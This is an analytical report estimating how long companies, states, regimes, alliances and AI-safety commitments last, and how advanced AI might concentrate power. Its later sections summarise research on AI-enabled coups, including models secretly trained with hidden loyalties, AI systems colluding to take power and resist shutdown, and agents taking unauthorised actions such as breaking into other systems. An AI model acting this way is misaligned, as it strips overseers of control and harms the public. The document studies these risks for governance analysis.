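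Researchers estimate h by dividing the number of endings by the total time they observed all the actors. Suppose they follow four AI laboratories for ten years. One closes after two years, another after six, and the other two are still open at the end. That makes two endings in 28 laboratory-years, so h is about 0.07 per year and the half-life is about ten years. Averaging only the two laboratories that closed would give a lifespan of four years, which is far too short because it ignores the two that survived.

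When several independent events could each end something, their hazard rates add up. Suppose a company's pledge ends if another firm buys the company (7% a year), if a new chief executive drops the pledge (10%), or if the current managers change their minds (20%). The total hazard is 37% a year, which gives the pledge a half-life of less than two years, while the company's own half-life, at 7% a year, is about ten. These figures are invented, but any commitment that depends on an organisation's survival has a hazard at least as high as the organisation's.

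### Lifespans of different actors

**Companies.** *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies that traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. It found that a company had about a 50% chance of disappearing within the next decade, regardless of its age or sector. According to *Scale* (2017), by Geoffrey West, one of the paper's four researchers, 45% of the companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, while only about 9% went bankrupt or closed down. The difference matters for control of AI because a buyer gets the company's models and often keeps its staff.

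**States.** Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, and argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are particularly likely to die. Knowt's student notes of the same title give her count as 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, a second-hand figure that needs some caution. The standard list of independent states covers roughly 14,000 years of statehood over that period, which would put a state's chance of dying near 0.4% a year and the half-life at almost two hundred years.

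Violent state death almost stopped after 1945, a change that average doesn't show. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, attributes the decline to an American-backed norm against conquest and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

**Autocratic regimes.** Geddes and colleagues cover autocracies from 1946 to 2010. They count a regime as ended when its leadership group loses power or the basic rules for choosing leaders change, whether or not democracy follows. Most of these endings did not lead to democracy. The averages vary between versions of the data, but military regimes have typically lasted less than ten years, regimes built around one ruler between ten and fifteen, and dominant-party regimes more than twenty. Other officers carry out most of the coups against military rulers, who also often negotiate the military's withdrawal from government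 when the economy fails or protests grow.

Averages like these understate how long the most durable regimes last if they leave out regimes that still exist. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, already longer than the Soviet regime, which lasted 74 years. Few other regimes have reached that age, so it's hard to use them to estimate how much longer the Party will govern.

**International organisations.** Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) studied intergovernmental organisations from 1815 to 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist, although many scholars had assumed this was rare. Governments may give a defunct organisation's work to a new one, as they did when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) examines what happens after organisations end, and cites a standard dataset in which 200 of 534 had done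 so.

An organisation can also exist without achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls organisations "zombies" if they continue to operate but make no progress towards their mandates. In her sample of international economic organisations since 1950, about 52% were alive and functioning, 38% were zombies and 10% were essentially dead. Organisations whose secretariats could attract talented staff and act on their own were more likely to stay active. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record to help distinguish a temporary lull from decline. The US–China dialogue on AI is too new to have such a record.

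One in six withdrawals from international organisations precedes the organisation's death. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, however, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a single departure is unlikely to cause it, because the remaining members can adapt. The departure of a region's dominant state can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation. Several departures are more dangerous because they can take away much of the funding and leadership.

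**Alliances.** Members can let an alliance expire, replace it with a new agreement or break it early. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years into their ten-year non-aggression pact. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) studies decisions to break or renegotiate an alliance before its scheduled end, not whether allies keep their promises in a war. It finds that members are more likely to end an alliance early when its value to them changes, for example when a new threat appears or a member finds other allies.

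Changes of government can matter too, though less in democracies. Between 1919 and 2001, countries were more likely to break a two-country alliance early after a non-democracy gained a leader with different domestic supporters, but the same change in a democracy had no effect. This gives some reason to think a treaty on AI could outlast an American election.

**Parties and NGOs.** The evidence here is thinner. Bolleyer, Correa and Katz's *Political Party Mortality in Established Party Systems* (2019) distinguishes parties that dissolve from parties that merge, but it covers only established party systems, so it can't give a lifespan for a ruling party in an autocracy. There are sound studies of NGOs in single countries. Burger and Owens's *Receive Grants or Perish?* (2013) followed Ugandan NGOs and found that those with grants were more likely to survive. No study seems to offer a half-life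 for NGOs worldwide, and one would be hard to estimate because many small NGOs stop working without telling anyone.

| Study | Actors | What counts as an ending | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daepp and colleagues | Public companies, North America, 1950–2009 | The company stops reporting separately, for example after a merger or bankruptcy | Half-life of about 10 years |
| Fazal | States since 1816 | Another state formally takes over foreign policy | About a quarter died, on a second-hand count |
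| Geddes and colleagues | Autocracies, 1946–2010 | The ruling group or the rules for choosing leaders change | Dominant-party regimes last longest |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | Intergovernmental organisations, 1815–2015 | The organisation ceases to exist | More than a third died |
| Gray | International economic organisations since 1950 | Activity essentially stops; zombies are a separate group | 10% dead, 38% zombies |
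| Leeds and Savun | Military alliances | Members break or renegotiate the treaty early | Changed circumstances make this more likely |

The rows can't be used to rank the actors because the studies define death differently. A company that merges with a competitor counts as dead in the first study, while a state can change its constitution, government and economic system and still count as alive in the second. If researchers counted every change of ruling party as the death of a state, democracies would look less stable than most dictatorships.

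### Why past rates can mislead

New companies close much faster than the constant hazard of public companies would suggest. *On the Mortality of Companies* examines yearly cohorts of American start-ups, each with more than 500,000 companies. In official US data, about half of new businesses close within five years and about 65% within ten. The hazard is therefore about 14% a year over the first five years and 7% over the next five.

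The average hazard can fall as companies age even if no company becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to disappear first. Suppose half of all start-ups are fragile, with a constant hazard of 50% a year, and the other half are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 2%. After five years, about 8% of the fragile companies and 90% of the sturdy ones remain, and the average hazard among the survivors is 6% a year, down from 26% at the start.

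Companies that list on a stock exchange have usually got through this early period, so a half-life for public companies is a poor guide to a private AI start-up, as Anthropic was until November 2026. Even now that Anthropic is public, the ten-year half-life is probably too short for it, at least for mergers, because few buyers could afford a company worth about $1.3 trillion. But Anthropic also depends on rented chips and a fast-moving product, and an average across sixty years and all business sectors doesn't reflect either.

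Rapid technical change makes all these rates less reliable. The companies that Daepp and colleagues studied operated through the arrival of computers and the internet, and their hazard still stayed approximately constant, which is some evidence that new technology does not change it. But the near disappearance of conquest after 1945 shows that a rate can change abruptly when the conditions behind it do. A forecaster could start with the historical half-life and then ask which of the usual causes of death still apply.

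### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. The original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require.

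Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge. It relies instead on a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some external review. It keeps an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause.

Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. One executive was more direct about the competitive reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Because of this prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise will probably last longer than an unconditional one, but it also restrains the company less.

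In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticises Anthropic for giving up on hard commitments and says it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He also credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and notes that laws in California and New York now include the idea. So although Anthropic dropped its pledge, part of the commitment survives in laws that the company can't change by itself.

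The pledge lasted 29 months. Anthropic lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including three that followed version 3.0 within about three months. The number of revisions is a bad measure of instability, though, because many may be minor and a single one can remove the central promise. One pledge's ending is also weak evidence of how long such pledges generally last. If they have a constant risk of ending each month, one that ends after 29 months is statistically compatible with a half-life anywhere from about six months to more than sixty years.

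Some commitments end because the company has done what it promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed a goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had promised to build an internal method that would do at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme at finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who counted every goal that left the roadmap as a broken promise would be wrong about this one. But Anthropic judged its own success, so an outsider may want more evidence before counting the promise as kept.

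Anthropic slowed down anyway, nine months after it dropped the pledge. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The delay gives it six more weeks for safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it.

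Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, so the old pledge would not necessarily have required it. The delay shows that Anthropic is willing to slow down somewhat for safety without a binding rule, but not that it would stop for a year if a competitor were about to overtake it, which is the situation the old pledge was meant for. Anthropic's new shareholders may also have views on a longer pause.

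### Executive orders and changes of president

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and it required some developers to test their systems and report to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, with *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which also revoked many other orders.

Work started under an executive order can continue after the order is revoked. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, noted that the new administration still had to decide how to handle projects already under way. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

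Trump has also reversed himself. In May 2026 he put off signing an order on AI oversight, then signed a revised one less than two weeks later (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The revised order, signed in June, set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to advanced models (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). The federal government thus went from compulsory reporting to none and then to voluntary access in less than eighteen months, although the United States was equally stable as a state throughout.

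A constant hazard fits executive orders badly, because much of the risk falls on the day a president from the other party takes office. Suppose the opposition has a 50% chance of winning the next presidential election and a 90% chance of revoking an order if it does. The order then has a 55% chance of surviving the inauguration, whether it is three months or three years old. For someone planning to rely on an order, the date of the next inauguration is therefore more useful than the average lifespan of past orders.

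### What the November 2026 elections have changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which used Associated Press race calls. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Democrats had secured at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so Republicans still controlled both chambers in early December, and the elections had produced no federal law on AI.

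The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would require the largest AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January.

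Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the president's intervention at Nvidia. Investigations don't need the president's signature, so they will probably be the elections' first federal effects. Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists and has announced stricter export checks, though the scandal would have given it reason to do both even if Republicans had won. Democrats are less united on how to organise their own work. Some incoming committee leaders have reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take part of their jurisdiction.

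New laws are harder to pass. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. NPR reported that Trump told an interviewer just before the vote, "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade Trump to sign it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. This more cautious view seems better supported so far. Hashim wrote the morning after the election, and his forecast depends on Trump changing his mind, for which there is still little evidence.

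The elections also gave House seats to Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who designed two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Both had help from Public First, an Anthropic-funded group. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, compared with 41 of 48 for its opponent, Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future did better partly because it spent money on safe seats.

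Voters had a more direct effect on data centres, passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they range from bans to zoning rules, so the number exaggerates how much construction they will stop. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, where they can pass AI laws without Trump's consent.

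The executive branch's AI policy has changed little since 2 November. The June order, the voluntary accord and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic don't depend on which party runs Congress. Trump can keep them until January 2029 unless a court intervenes, a new law overrides them or the companies leave the accord. But Senate Democrats can block his nominees for the agencies that carry out these policies.

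If Congress passes a law, a later president won't be able to revoke it alone, but laws don't always last either. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2024 and a weaker replacement in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the first law but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The first law lasted two years, less time than Anthropic's pledge.

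## How advanced AI would change power, coordination and stability

The records of how long companies, regimes and alliances last come from a time when people did all the governing, fighting and research. If AI takes over much of that work, an actor's power, coordination and stability could change faster than anyone can collect new data. Most arguments about these changes focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly every task by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it already exists.

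### How a small lead could grow

A developer that uses AI to do its research might pull away from a rival that is only slightly behind. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third a little under 7. The leader finishes its tenth generation after about 45 months, when a rival following the same path three months behind is still working on its eighth. The three-month gap has grown from a quarter of a generation of progress at the start to more than two generations.

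If research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up, however, a three-month lead soon hardly matters. If each generation takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. It isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. The example also assumes that the leader has enough chips for its experiments and that nobody steals its models.

Developers' own figures suggest that AI already does a lot of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covers a figure Anthropic reported in June 2026. A headline in The Decoder gives a higher one, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic did the counting itself, and outsiders can't easily check the results. Share of code is also a poor measure of research, because somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

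As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job gets faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job gets about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the job would get only five times faster, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI instantly did 99%, the job could get 100 times faster. A developer that automates the last few tasks before its rivals do could therefore gain a great deal quite suddenly. Anthropic's speed-up can't be calculated from its figure, since 80% of the code may be much less than 80% of the working time.

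Anthropic also sells its coding tool, Claude Code, which accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, according to The Next Web. Selling the tool speeds up other developers too, so a company's lead would probably grow fastest if it kept its best model to itself.

Extra compute may also help a developer more than proportionally. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, so each copy gets more done. If the better model makes each copy 15% more productive, for example, total output is 2.3 times as high (2 × 1.15). Epoch adds that the extra output may lower prices, which would reduce the gain.

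### Company, state or coalition

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project got very far ahead. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it presents the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can align AGI, meaning that they can make it pursue the aims they choose.
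2. Whoever governs the first AGI project therefore decides what its AI systems aim for, and what their successors aim for.
3. In a large "intelligence explosion", AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence, which is far more capable than people.
4. Unless others act quickly, the project can then dominate the world, for example by automating almost the whole economy, building an army and disarming other powers without bloodshed.

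At that point the project would be a de facto world government. It could give power back, but only if it chose to.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the fourth step. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to cancel out nuclear deterrence with AI, such as finding an enemy's submarines or building a perfect missile defence. He argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues add that other writers expect spies to make any lead short-lived. These replies are persuasive about a lead of a year or two, but weaker against a lead of several generations, because nobody can say which countermeasures would still work.

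Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to reach the fourth step. The company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company, take it over, or threaten to do so. A government project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain until they got a copy of the model. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop because it would have more force, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

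Forethought would also prefer the coalition. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, and the members have experience of governing, which company boards lack. Forethought wants only democracies to take part. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison makes excluding most of humanity look minor, and people in the excluded countries might reasonably measure representation differently.

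A government can take over a company only if it notices the danger before the company is too strong to be taken over. Suppose officials need two months to find out about a secret model and another month to act. At today's pace, a developer could do little in three months that would help it resist an army. Near the end of the example above, it could complete two or three more generations of models. But a secret lead is useful to the company only until it needs things that are hard to hide, such as factories and weapons, and a government can cut off a data centre's electricity in minutes. The company would have to rely on less visible methods, such as hacking and persuasion, until it was strong enough to survive discovery.

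Forethought's reason for discounting companies is most convincing when progress is slow, but any project needs very fast progress to become a world government.

Officials may also prefer to share a company's power. A president who could use the company's AI to stay in office would have a reason to protect it from regulators, courts and Congress. The president and the company's managers would then in effect be one actor that controlled others, including the rest of the government, though the arrangement might look like an ordinary government contract to outsiders.

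Dependence on a company's AI also weakens a government's threat to seize it. The Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude, even though several competitors wanted the work. If a single company's AI ran the country's air defences and payments, and no competitor had a comparable system, officials would hesitate to do anything that might interrupt it. The company could deter seizure further by selling shares to millions of voters and placing data centres abroad. Most of the US government's powers over a developer are also better suited to stopping its work than to running it.

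These problems make a company more likely to gain control of a country, but mostly with help from inside the state. A company that defied a united and attentive government would probably still lose.

### RAND's scenarios

Forethought assumes that one project gets far ahead. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also covers the case where several actors develop AGI at about the same time. Its eight scenarios combine those two possibilities with four geopolitical outcomes.

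| Outcome | Several actors in a close race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Democracies share a lead and keep chips from their rivals | The US government directs its companies' work, and others trail by more than a year |
| Its adversaries gain | China reaches rough parity, and a new cold war begins | AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China spreads it abroad |
| Both lose | AGI spreads to many states, companies and criminals | AI systems cooperate to take power from people |
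| Development stops | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers partly evade | China fears falling behind for good and risks a war, perhaps over Taiwan |

The scenarios draw on published research and 26 interviews. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their effects and don't claim they are the most probable. The number of developers doesn't determine who benefits, since each column contains good and bad outcomes for the United States.

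The assumed cost of building AGI also matters. If AGI is cheap to build, it spreads to almost everyone, and if it stays expensive, the United States and China dominate. It also matters whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. In the scenario where the United States leads alone, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government decides not to let it spread. Pavel and colleagues leave open whether being first is worth much, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits.

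None of the eight scenarios ends with a company, or a president allied with one, in charge of a country. This gap is significant because an alliance with a president could avoid the main obstacle that Forethought thinks a company would face.

### Organisations whose members all want the same thing

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could also change how large an organisation can grow before it becomes unmanageable. Many industries favour large companies because they can spread fixed costs over more customers. If a monopoly that makes chips merges with one that rents out computing, the chips can also change hands at cost, without a second profit margin. But companies stop growing at some point, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.

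Suppose each worker adds $200,000 a year to a company's output, and each pair of workers costs it $20 a year in meetings, office politics and checking up on one another. The ten-thousandth worker creates 9,999 new pairs, which cost about $200,000 a year, so the company should stop growing there. If AI workers reduced the cost of each pair by 90%, the best size would be about 100,000 workers.

Dai thinks that almost all of a company's internal coordination costs could disappear if every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted. No worker would hide information to win a promotion, and nobody would need to monitor anyone else. A country might then put its whole economy under one AI, perhaps one loyal to its leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

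The argument covers only the costs of conflicting aims. A copy of an AI in Rotterdam may have the same aims as a copy in Osaka and still not know what that copy has just learned. In Williamson's model of hierarchy, 90% of an instruction survives each layer. Suppose that conflicting aims cause seven of the ten percentage points lost and misunderstanding causes the other three. Workers with identical aims would then preserve 97% at each layer. After seven layers, 81% of an instruction would survive, compared with 48% before, but misunderstanding would still limit an organization's size.

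Managers in the Soviet Union had reasons to lie to the central planners, and the planners couldn't have processed all the information even if the managers had been honest. AI might help with both problems. But a single planner has no competitors to expose its mistakes, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, whereas in a human organisation a colleague who disagrees is sometimes right.

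RAND's authoritarian scenario includes a similar argument about rulers. Dictators struggle to get honest advice because subordinates are afraid to give them bad news, and a loyal AI might tell them the truth. Pavel and colleagues say only that such a system would "presumably" be truthful. That is open to doubt, because the same frightened subordinates would have to train it, and they might prefer a system that agreed with the ruler.

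AI might also help separate actors cooperate. Rendall and colleagues write that it could help governments monitor arms-control agreements and make binding commitments. In the repeated game between two developers, quicker detection makes cheating less attractive. But AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. So AI might make most agreements easier to verify, while agreements about AI itself stay hard to verify.

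### Leaders who no longer need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to collect taxes. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. If a leader can replace soldiers, officials and engineers with loyal AI systems, those people can no longer stop him by refusing to cooperate.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone, and that model might pass the hidden loyalty to models it helps build. A small group could keep the best system for itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents or design weapons.

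Suppose a coup needs help from 50 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real officials watch one another, and many join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figures could be quite different, but replacing officials with AI would probably still raise the chance that nobody refuses.

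The same reasoning applies inside companies. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because the company could hardly have operated without them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has sketched one future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For a while those 100 people might have more influence than employees do now, because their work would limit the company's speed, as Amdahl's law implies. They would lose that influence once AI could do their jobs too.

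A legislature could require government AI systems, including AI soldiers and officials, to refuse illegal commands, and let several independent bodies inspect how developers train them. This might be a better safeguard than human conscience, since a general needs only some of his soldiers to go along with a coup, while copies of one well-trained model would all refuse. But somebody has to impose the requirement before a leader who would object to it controls the systems. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon refused to accept even two much narrower limits.

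A coup also needs physical force, because software can't occupy a parliament building. A government would need years and many people's help to build enough armed robots to replace an army, so others would have time to notice, unless AI greatly speeds up manufacturing too.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

An actor that gained power through AI might also keep it for much longer than past rulers did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make an institution extraordinarily stable. They argue that people could preserve a detailed statement of the institution's aims without losing any information and, with enough investment, could build AI systems that would probably pursue those aims competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they argue, it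 could continue for at least millions of years.

The easiest part to believe is that an institution could preserve the information. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year. The institution could keep five copies in different places, compare them every year and repair any that differ from the majority. It would lose the original only if at least three copies failed in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1% over a million years. A fault that affected every copy at once would be a much greater danger.

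The institution would have to be far more durable than any that has existed. A half-life of a million years means an annual risk of collapse of about 0.00007%, and states have historically collapsed at about five thousand times that rate. Finnveden and colleagues examine what has made institutions unstable in the past, and AI would have to remove or greatly reduce each cause.

| Cause of instability | How AI might remove it | What would have to be true |
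|---|---|---|
| Leaders age and die | AI systems could run indefinitely | Their aims are clear enough to guide decisions in situations the founders never imagined |
| Members rebel | AI could do the work of officials and soldiers | The AI systems stay loyal |
| New technology or social change favours other values | The institution could detect and suppress such changes | It can recognise a threat early enough |
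| Foreign powers intervene | A world institution would have no strong rivals | Most major powers join, and none of the rest can catch up |

Loyalty over such a long time may be the hardest to guarantee. People's values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change, rather than a separate, fixed list of goals. If AI systems work in a similar way, learning could gradually change their goals. The institution could regularly restart them from stored copies or ask an original copy to review important decisions. But the original would depend on newer systems for all its information about the present, and they could mislead it.

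*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what is feasible, with little on how likely it is. The need for broad agreement among the major powers is a large obstacle to a lasting institution, since the United States and China have agreed on little so far. A single country with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need that agreement, so its dominance may be both the most realistic route to such an institution and the most alarming. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution, make an AGI want to enforce it, and give the AGI the means to do so. Forethought isn't very confident that anyone will do this, but thinks the chance is high enough to prepare for.

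Today's AI systems are nowhere near this durable. Developers release new models every few months, and whoever controls the next round of training can change a model's aims. A promise that is only trained into a model is therefore easier to reverse than a law.

A very durable coalition would be a disaster if its founders chose badly. Forethought therefore wants any coalition that builds AGI to start with temporary rules, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and to renegotiate them after a set number of years. But a coalition strong enough to rule the world might decide not to renegotiate. Forethought also wants each country's share of the votes to be fixed, so that no country can gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. It acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair to countries whose populations grew.

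AI could make the world much less stable before any such institution exists. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might start a war because it fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if the fear is mistaken. RAND's scenario of a Chinese move against Taiwan follows the same logic. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster progress towards AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Her view is more plausible if both sides advance together and can see each other's progress, because governments have more reason to panic when they can't tell how far behind they are.

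### If AI spreads too quickly for anyone to control

All these arguments assume that an actor can keep the best AI long enough to benefit from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena's scale, which works like chess ratings. Anthropic's model was first with 1,503 points, and OpenAI's had 1,481. A 22-point lead means users would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Even against DeepSeek, which was 79 points behind, the figure would be only 61%.

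But a close contest doesn't prove that control is impossible, because the ratings leave out any models that developers haven't released. Gaps can also widen again, as the gap between closed and open-weight models did in 2025.

Access to chips will probably affect how far AI spreads more than access to models will. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the chokepoints that make nuclear technology easier to control. Two years later they thought that export controls on chips could strongly affect how many actors can develop advanced AI. The later view fits the evidence better, since anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. If AGI could run well on ordinary computers, chip controls would matter much less, and comparing states and companies would be of little use in working out who controlled AI.

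Wide access to advanced AI would still leave some actors much better off than others. Those with secure infrastructure and a government that can respond quickly would suffer less from AI-assisted crime and sabotage. A comparison of actors would then depend mostly on how well each could withstand other people's use of AI.

### If the owner doesn't control the system

An actor can also own the best AI in the world and fail to control it. In RAND's scenario of an AI coup, a few companies race to build AGI, and militaries come to depend on it. The AI systems then work together for their own ends until people can no longer switch them off. According to Pavel and colleagues, this could happen only if the systems developed aims that conflict with people's, human supervision and technical safeguards failed, and the systems cooperated with one another and were together able to overthrow governments.

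Some evidence already supports parts of this. Experiments have produced AI systems that learned goals their designers didn't intend. People who supervise automated systems often defer to them, especially when decisions are urgent or hard to check. Some developers plan to use AI to supervise more advanced AI, which might work well but could also allow errors to accumulate. Early research suggests that language models can collude, though on a far smaller scale than a coup would require.

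In 2026 leading developers also disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computer systems. This is good evidence that a developer's safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that AI could take power from a government, because people were still able to stop the agents and investigate what they had done.

The possibility of losing control of an AI system changes which actors look strongest. Suppose one developer has a 60% chance of building the leading system and a 50% chance of controlling it if it does. A slower, more careful rival has a 40% chance of building the system and a 90% chance of controlling it. The faster developer would rank first on chips and talent alone, but it has a 30% chance of both building and controlling the system, compared with 36% for the careful one. There is a 34% chance that neither will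 control it.

Rendall and colleagues think racing makes this worse, because each side is tempted to cut back on safety to stay ahead. They want the United States to put more effort into AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are wrong about that, American restraint could hurt the United States, though it would also lose a race if nobody controlled the winning system.

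A leader who used AI to seize power would be in a particularly weak position to control the AI. As a comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out, he would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. The officials and soldiers he no longer needed would also have been best placed to help him if the AI turned against him.

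## Combining the measures into one assessment

Different actors will often rank first on power, coordination and stability. An assessor has to combine the three measures to say which actor is most likely to control advanced AI, and the method they choose can change the answer.

### Adding and multiplying

The most familiar method is a weighted sum. The assessor puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a coalition of governments has more power than anyone else and a 77% chance of lasting five years, so it scores 1 for power and 0.77 for stability. But its members can't agree on anything, so it scores 0 for coordination. A company scores 0.33 for power, 0.70 for stability and 0.9 for coordination. If power makes up half of the total and the other two a quarter each, the coalition gets 0.69 and the company 0.57. The coalition ranks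 higher even though it can't make decisions, because in a weighted sum a high score for power can make up for a zero for coordination.

Multiplying the scores prevents this. The coalition's product is zero, and the company's is 0.33 × 0.70 × 0.9, or about 0.21. In 2010 the United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. It now multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root instead of averaging them, so a high income makes up less for poor health.

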